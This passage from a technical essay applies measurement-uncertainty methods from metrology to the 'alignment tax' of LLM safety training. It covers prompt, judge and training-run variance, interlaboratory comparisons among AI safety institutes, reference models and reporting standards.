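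The largest row, the prompt effect, has the weakest evidence because none of the studies discussed so far measured how safety training changes that effect within one model. Seleznyov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.0 pp across formats for GPT-4.1, which would contribute 1.41 pp to the tax if none of it cancelled in the subtraction. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 5.2 pp, and about 2.5 pp would remain even if two-thirds of the effect cancelled. Most of the published taxes come from models closer to 8B in size.

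The table puts the published figures into the budget where they exist and keeps paper A's values elsewhere. All values are in percentage points.

| Source | Illustrative | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1.14 | 1.14 (kept) | 1.14 (kept) |
| Prompt-by-model interaction | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Training run | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Repeated runs | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Answer extraction | 0.58 | 0.58 (kept) | 0.58 (kept) |
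| Expanded uncertainty | ±4.5 | ±3.8 | ±4.7 |

The MMLU column takes its repeated-run value from MMLU-Pro, and both columns mix results from different models. The columns show only that the illustrative total is realistic. Using a small model's prompt effect of 2.5 pp would raise the MMLU figure to ±5.6.

### A better design and its cost

Even with an unlimited number of questions, Paper A's uncertainty would still be ±3.9 pp if nothing else changed, because the item row accounts for only a quarter of the total.

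Using ten prompts helps more and can be done without extra answers. The researchers can divide the 1,000 questions into ten groups of 100 and use a different prompt for each group, giving both models the same prompt for each question. The item row stays at 1.14 pp, while the prompt row falls from 1.5 to 1.5/√10, or 0.47 pp. The table shows the effect of this and further changes. It counts one answer per question for each model, including every retrained model.

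| Design | Largest row | Expanded uncertainty | Answers | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1,000 questions, one prompt | Prompts, 44% | ±4.5 pp | 2,000 | 1 |
| Ten prompts | Items, 42% | ±3.5 pp | 2,000 | 1 |
| Ten prompts, three training runs | Items, 53% | ±3.1 pp | 4,000 | 3 |
| Ten prompts, 4,000 questions | Training run, 47% | ±2.9 pp | 8,000 | 1 |
| Ten prompts, three training runs, 4,000 questions | Training run and extraction, 23% each | ±2.4 pp | 16,000 | 3 |

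If the measured tax stayed at 3.0 pp, the last design would put it clearly above zero. No single row would still dominate, so further progress would require improving several at once. The easiest remaining step is to score by hand the answers that the harness could not read. There would be at most 160 of these if the failure rate were at most 1%. Scoring them, and checking a sample of the other answers for misreadings, could nearly eliminate the extraction row and reduce the uncertainty to about ±2.1 pp.

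Asking every question under all ten prompts would be less efficient. With 1,000 questions and three training runs, it would take 40,000 answers and give about ±2.6 pp, if changing the prompt alters individual answers about as often as a rerun does. It is still better for a benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond, which has no more questions to add. It also shows how much the tax varies between prompts, whereas with only 100 questions per prompt, the tax under each prompt has a standard error of 3.6 pp, too large to detect an interaction of 1.5 pp.

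At the price Messing paid for 50,760 safety labels, 16,000 short answers would cost about $4, though long reasoning would cost far more. Retraining is the main expense. *DACE* needed a single machine with eight A100 processors for a run, but repeated the training for only one of its three models. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 20,000 processor-hours per model, so training each model two more times would have been a major project.

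Saved checkpoints can partly substitute for repeated training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, half with different random starting points and half with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between those models also varied more between the last checkpoints of one run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Researchers can therefore use checkpoints to tell which benchmarks need repeated training most. However, the standard deviation between checkpoints can still differ from the one between models, and these models underwent pretraining rather than safety training.

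### Comparing the result with paper B

Suppose that paper B used ten prompts and three training runs and reports 1.0 ± 3.1 pp. Laboratories compare such results with the normalized error, the difference divided by the root sum of squares of the expanded uncertainties:

E = |x_A − x_B| / √(U_A² + U_B²)

With paper A's original uncertainty, this ratio is 2.0/√(4.5² + 3.1²), or 0.37. NIST requires a value below 1 and highlights values from 0.7 to 1 as possible problems, so the two results don't conflict.

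Passing this test proves little when the uncertainties are large. Paper B could have reported anything from about −2.5 to 8.5 pp and still passed. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, found the same weakness in comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure measurements, where unstable equipment made it easier to pass. They favour criteria that can also return "inconclusive", and this comparison is inconclusive. The difference between the two taxes is 2.0 ± 5.5 pp, which is compatible both with no difference and with paper A's tax being 7 pp larger. If paper A adopted its best design from the table, E would be 0.51, and the uncertainty of the difference would still be ±3.9 pp.

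Leaving rows out of a budget can create an apparent conflict between two results. If both papers tested 4,000 questions and listed only the item row, they would report 3.0 ± 1.14 and 1.0 ± 1.14 pp. E would then be 1.24, which would suggest a conflict. NIST treats an unusually small uncertainty as a possible sign that something is missing.

The calculation can also roughly compare the two STAR-1 taxes of 27.1 and 2.4 pp. If each has an assumed uncertainty of ±4.5 pp, E is about 3.9. Under IUPAC's definition of *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), written for analytical chemists, such a result means either that a measurement was incorrect, perhaps because its uncertainty was underestimated, or that the measured quantity changed. The two papers started from different models, so the second explanation applies at least in part.

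### Shared questions and software

The formula for E assumes that the two papers' errors are independent. If they used the same questions or software, some errors will be common to both and cancel in the comparison. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010), in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide*, give a version that allows for this:

ζ = |x_A − x_B| / √(u_A² + u_B² − 2r·u_A·u_B)

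Here u is the standard uncertainty and r is the correlation between the errors. The usual limit for ζ is 2, which is equivalent to a limit of 1 for E when both coverage factors are 2.

Suppose both papers use the design with ten prompts and three training runs, so each has an uncertainty of ±3.1 pp. If the papers share no sources of error, E is 0.46. If they instead use the same 1,000 questions, ten prompts and extraction code, they share the prompt and extraction errors. They also share the part of the item error that comes from training affecting some questions more than others, about 0.70 pp in the earlier example. These shared errors make up 43% of each paper's variance, so r is 0.43 and E rises to 0.60.

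Sharing therefore makes the comparison more sensitive to a real difference between the papers, but it doesn't make either paper's estimate of the tax more accurate. If the extraction code rejects a phrase that safety training makes common, both papers will overstate the tax by the same amount, and their estimates will agree.

### When paper B measured something else

This analysis assumes that the papers measured the same quantity. Suppose instead that paper A used free-form scoring and paper B used log-probability scoring. If refusals after training lower the model's accuracy by 2.0 pp under free-form scoring only, and other effects lower it by 1.0 pp under both methods, then paper A's 3.0 pp and paper B's 1.0 pp are both exactly right.

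If the researchers added prompts, questions and training runs, both uncertainties would shrink and E would grow until it indicated a conflict, even though neither paper contains an error. The low value of 0.37 is equally uninformative, because the two numbers need not agree. Kacker and colleagues restrict their test to results for the same measurand and point out that a shared unit isn't enough, since the distances from home to the office and from home to the moon are both in metres.

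A shared benchmark name isn't enough either. The three packages that Li and colleagues compared scored different parts of the model's output under the name TruthfulQA, and one model's scores differed by up to 21.7 pp. Treating that range as a rectangular distribution would add 6.3 pp to the standard uncertainty of a single score. The resulting interval of at least ±12.5 pp would cover all three packages without describing any one of them, and it would be too wide for almost any practical use.

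### How a safety score's budget differs

A safety score needs a row for the judge in place of answer extraction. Suppose training lowers the harmful-response rate on 400 requests from 10% to 4%, an improvement of 6.0 pp. An illustrative budget could look like this:

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.55 pp | 8% of labels change from harmful to safe and 2% the other way |
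| Wording of the requests | 2.0 pp | Assumed interaction between wording and model |
| Judge-by-model interaction | 2.8 pp | 2 pp for each model's rate, with one judge |
| Training run | 1.5 pp | Near the upper value in *DACE* |
| Repeated runs | 0.5 pp | Assumed shift between sessions |
| Combined | 4.1 pp | |

The improvement is 6.0 ± 8.2 pp, and the judge accounts for almost half of the variance. Four times as many requests would reduce the uncertainty only to ±7.7 pp, whereas four judges with independent errors would reduce it to ±6.6 pp. Messing projected a similar pattern for AILuminate, where using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and lower the standard error by only another 5%.

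The judge row can be much larger than 2.8 pp. On 2,000 adversarial requests, *DACE* lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 63.3 pp when scored by Qwen3Guard, 60.6 pp by WildGuard and 39.9 pp by GPT-4o. All three improvements are large, but their standard deviation is about 13 pp. Qwen3Guard had also supplied the training reward, which might have inflated its figure. But a defender trained with WildGuard's labels did almost as well when scored by Qwen3Guard, so training against the same judge can't fully explain the higher figure.

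Researchers could remove the judge row by defining the measurand as the share of responses that one named judge labels harmful. The uncertainty would shrink, but the claim would then be about that judge's labels. If the claim is about harm as people understand it, the budget still needs the row.

Safety scores can vary more between training runs than accuracy scores do. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. The 1.5 pp in the table would be too low for a model that varied this much.

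Safety scores near zero also need a different interval, since 1 ± 3% would include negative rates. On a set of 412 direct harmful requests, Qwen3Guard labelled none of the *DACE* defender's responses harmful. The usual formula would give a standard error of zero, but the upper limit for a test of this size with no failures is about 0.7%. GPT-4o labelled 1.0% of the responses to the same requests harmful. This exceeds the limit because the limit accounts only for the choice of requests, not the choice of judge.

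## How laboratories could make their results agree

In 2024, three national institutes tested the same AI model on the same school mathematics problems and got scores up to 6.5 percentage points apart. After they compared their code and corrected one result, the largest gap was 1.6 points. Metrologists run comparisons like this to measure how much laboratories disagree. AI evaluators could run them routinely, using fixed open-weight models as the shared test objects. However, the difference between laboratories' scores on one model is often a poor correction for their scores on another.

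### How a comparison exercise works

The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* treats repeatability (agreement between results under unchanged conditions) and reproducibility (agreement when conditions vary) as the two extremes of precision. A single laboratory can measure repeatability, but measuring reproducibility requires several laboratories.

The standard's basic model describes each result as

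y = m + B + e

where m is the general average, B is the laboratory's bias and e is random error within the laboratory. In the design from the second part of ISO's standard (2025), each laboratory measures the same sample several times. If each makes n measurements, then

s_L² = s_M² − s_r²/n

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, measures the scatter within laboratories, and s_M is the standard deviation of the laboratories' averages. Subtracting s_r²/n from s_M² removes the random error left in those averages and gives s_L², where s_L is the spread in laboratory bias. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, combines s_r and s_L.

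Suppose four laboratories each measure the alignment tax of the same two frozen models three times. Their averages are 1.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 6.0 pp, and results within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.9 pp. The standard deviation between laboratories, s_L, is then 1.8 pp, and the total standard deviation, s_R, is 2.0 pp, so repeating the test in only one laboratory would miss most of the variation. Two single results from the same laboratory should differ by more than 2.5 pp only about 5% of the time. For single results from two different laboratories, that limit is 5.6 pp.

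Four laboratories give only a rough estimate of how much averages vary between laboratories. If the averages follow a normal distribution, their true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. With ten laboratories, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Adding laboratories does not reveal an error that all of them share.

ISO's method also assumes that every laboratory measures an identical object in exactly the same way. The resulting s_R therefore applies only to the written procedure the laboratories followed, not to every use of the same benchmark. A procedure that doesn't specify the prompt will usually have a larger s_R than one that does.

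### What three institutes found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the 2024 exercise, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on GSM8K and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The standard deviations below are calculated from the published scores.

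| Institute | GSM8K before debugging | GSM8K after debugging | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | SQuAD2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 pp | 0.9 pp | 4.7 points | |

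On GSM8K, Singapore and the US used the same eight solved examples, yet their scores were the furthest apart. The institutes traced the disagreement to differences in how they extracted answers and how long they let the model reason. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore and the US were only 0.2 percentage points apart. The UK's score remained about 1.5 points lower, and the published figures don't show why.

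The UK and US institutes reported errors of ±0.6 and ±0.5 percentage points, which match the standard error from the choice of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. If all three institutes used the full test, their scores share most of that error, so it can't explain why the scores differ.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differ because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts and the US spent extra time optimising its own. The standard deviation of 4.7 points therefore indicates how far apart scores can be when laboratories use the same model and benchmark but different procedures, not how reproducible one method is.

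Later joint tests provide less evidence of how results vary between laboratories. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. In the third exercise, which tested AI agents, Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that other institutes translated tasks and checked the judges' labels, and that France and Korea also ran their own variations. This arrangement can show how judges perform in different languages, but not how much the main results would change if another laboratory ran the same test.

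*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives joint results, without separate figures for the British and American institutes. If both institutes ran the same tests, separate figures would have let readers compare their results.

A wider comparison would also need more laboratories that can run models themselves. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks and labelled responses in Kiswahili for the agent exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. A comparison among only the best-equipped institutes could understate how much evaluators in general disagree.

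### What a reference model can correct

A frozen open-weight model could serve as a reference object. Every laboratory would score it alongside its own models, and any difference from the accepted score would show how much the laboratory's setup shifts results. The laboratory could then subtract that shift from its other scores.

Correcting a laboratory's scores by the shift measured on a reference model removes the part of the shift that affects all models equally, but it adds the reference model's own interaction with the setup. If the shared effect has standard deviation σ, each model's interaction has standard deviation τ, and these are independent, the correction changes the error variance from σ² + τ² to 2τ². It therefore helps on average only if σ is larger than τ.

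Hugging Face's 2023 comparison of MMLU implementations shows how badly it can fail to correct every model's score by the difference measured on one reference model. Suppose the Berkeley code gives the accepted scores and LLaMA-65B is the reference model. EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA-65B 14.8 percentage points lower than the Berkeley code did, so the correction adds 14.8 points to every other model's harness score.

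| Model | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | −12.7 pp | +2.1 pp |
| LLaMA-13B | −9.3 pp | +5.5 pp |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.9 pp | +13.9 pp |
| Falcon-40B | −3.1 pp | +11.7 pp |
| RedPajama-7B | +7.1 pp | +21.9 pp |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | +7.1 pp | +21.9 pp |
| Falcon-7B | +9.6 pp | +24.4 pp |

The correction helps only for the two models most like the reference and makes the results worse for the other five. Even so, a shift of 14.8 percentage points in a model whose weights had not changed would have alerted any laboratory to the difference in software. Reference models are therefore more reliable for detecting problems than for correcting scores.

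Corrections are less useful for an alignment tax than for a single score. If a laboratory tests a model before and after alignment training in the same configuration, it adds the same correction to both scores, and the tax stays the same. The correction can change the tax only when the two scores come from different configurations.

A reference pair, consisting of an open model and a frozen copy that has gone through safety training, would be more useful. If most laboratories measured a tax of 4 pp for the pair and one measured 7 pp, the setup at that one laboratory would probably be exaggerating the loss, perhaps because its harness misreads the trained model's answers. The laboratory could justify subtracting 3 pp from its other taxes only if its own safety training changed answers in a similar way to the pair's. Testing several pairs made with different training methods would show how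 well the correction carries over from one method to another. Because the pairs are frozen, they can't show how the tax varies between training runs, so an uncertainty budget would still need a separate row for that variation.

Laboratories can test a model with the same weights and still get different scores if they store those weights in different number formats. Li and colleagues recalculated 54 of their scores with the weights in a 16-bit format instead of a 4-bit one. The median change was 1.7 percentage points, and the largest was 20.7. A reference model therefore needs a specified number format and chat template as well as specified weights.

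### Recipes, guidelines and disclosure cards

Some groups have tried to standardise the procedure. OLMES, a 2024 recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, specifies the prompt format, solved examples and scoring for a set of multiple-choice tests. It scores models both by the letter and by the text of the answer, and takes the better result. This is reasonable for comparing weak and strong models, but an alignment tax could then compare a "before" score based on letters with an "after" score based on text. Researchers who use OLMES to measure an alignment tax should report both the letter and text scores.

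NIST's general guidance, AI 800-2, appears to remain a draft. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates advanced AI, announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft offers voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and to have evaluators vary prompts and report the variance between runs. Unless the guidance calls for varied prompts, an evaluator could follow it and still publish an interval that omits a major source of uncertainty.

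In July 2026 the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which still linked to the NIST draft. It recommends scoring all models identically but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also recommends recording the model version, host, code version, prompts and settings, and keeping full logs. These records would have helped explain many of the discrepancies between published alignment taxes. However, the guidance excludes refusal tests, so it covers only the capability side of an alignment tax.

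Two of the guidance's suggestions have statistical drawbacks. It advises evaluators who tune prompts to report results only on questions they didn't use for tuning, typically 20 to 30% of the test. This prevents biased scores, but if 250 of 1,000 questions remain, the item row in paper A's budget would double from 1.14 to 2.28 pp. The guidance also suggests checking for faulty hosting by comparing scores on an exploratory set with published results, but the suggested set of 2 to 5 questions would expose only a gross failure.

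Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card called GRID for each model and benchmark. It lists:

- the exact configuration, including the number format and an identifier for the weights
- the score under that configuration
- the lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of configurations
- how often pass-or-fail verdicts and model rankings change within that set
- what the evaluator did not vary

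For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the social-bias test BBQ, the card would show scores from 33.1% to 86.0%, with an average of 69.4%. If the pass mark were 70%, the model would pass under one configuration and fail under the other in about half of all pairs.

A card for an alignment tax would also need to list the tax under each configuration, because the separate ranges for the "before" and "after" scores don't show how much of the variation cancels in the subtraction.

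Whoever fills in the card can also choose a flattering set of configurations. On CrowS-Pairs, Li and colleagues found that up to 25% of configurations gave a different verdict from the majority on a pair of models. Leaving out one of the four templates would reduce that figure to zero. They acknowledge this and say that an authority other than the claimant would have to govern a version fit for regulators.

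### One configuration or a spread over many

If all papers used one standard configuration, their results would no longer differ because of their prompts. Fixing the prompt in paper A's definition of the tax would remove the largest entry from its uncertainty budget and reduce the uncertainty from ±4.5 to ±3.4 pp. But the result would then apply only to that prompt, and all the papers would share any bias it introduced.

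Reporting the spread over many configurations supports a broader claim but requires more model answers. Testing two models on 1,000 questions takes 2,000 answers with one prompt and 20,000 with ten. Evaluators would also have to check that each prompt works with the extraction rule, or the spread would mostly reflect extraction errors.

A standard set of ten prompts would be better than either extreme. Researchers with little money could divide the questions among the prompts, as in the earlier design, and estimate the average tax with 2,000 answers. Better-funded researchers could run every combination and publish the spread. Their results would be comparable because both groups would estimate the same average. The scoring rule should stay fixed throughout, since changing it can change the quantity being measured.

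### Cost, tuning to the standard, and incentives

Scoring a reference pair doubles the number of answers in a study that compares one model before and after training. For short answers, this is a minor expense. For long reasoning or agent tasks, laboratories could save money by testing the pair once for each version of their software and citing the result in later papers. The network's guidance leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should prioritise. Scoring a reference pair and using several prompts are sensible first choices when measuring an alignment tax, because both are much cheaper than repeating the safety training.

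Any public standard also lets developers tune a model to the standard prompts, which could raise the model's scores without any gain in ability.

Withheld questions are a partial defence. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, with common metrics and scoring. Its first tasks involve images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST plans to add language tasks later and warns against treating early results as a guide to performance in every application. The programme could measure an alignment tax if a developer submitted both the finished model and the version from before safety training. Having one organisation run all the tests avoids differences between laboratories,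 but any bias in its setup would affect every result.

Organisers could apply the same idea to prompts by drawing them from a large approved collection only after developers have submitted their models. Frozen reference models would also help, because nobody can tune them afterwards. If new models gain 5 pp on the public prompts but not on the withheld ones, while the reference models' scores don't change on either, tuning is a likely explanation. The reference models would need replacing periodically, because laboratories can't learn much about their setups from a model that fails almost every question on a new benchmark.

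The weak incentive to report uncertainty fully is harder to fix. A tax of 1.0 ± 3.1 pp looks less impressive than a tax of 1.0 pp with no interval, even if the evidence is identical. An author who lists every source of uncertainty may therefore seem less careful than one who omits most of them. Comparison exercises give laboratories some reason to report uncertainty fully, because a laboratory that understates it is more likely to fail the normalized-error test. Organisers would also have to limit how much uncertainty a laboratory can report, since large uncertainties make the test easy to pass.

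Public institutes have less reason than developers and academic authors to hide a wide interval. UK AISI and CAISI published a wider interval for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability than for other models, and explained that their estimate relied on one benchmark with 41 tasks. Developers and academic authors are more likely to publish wide intervals if conferences and journals require an interval for the tax itself and results for a common reference pair. An honest author would then no longer be at a disadvantage to competitors who report only two scores.
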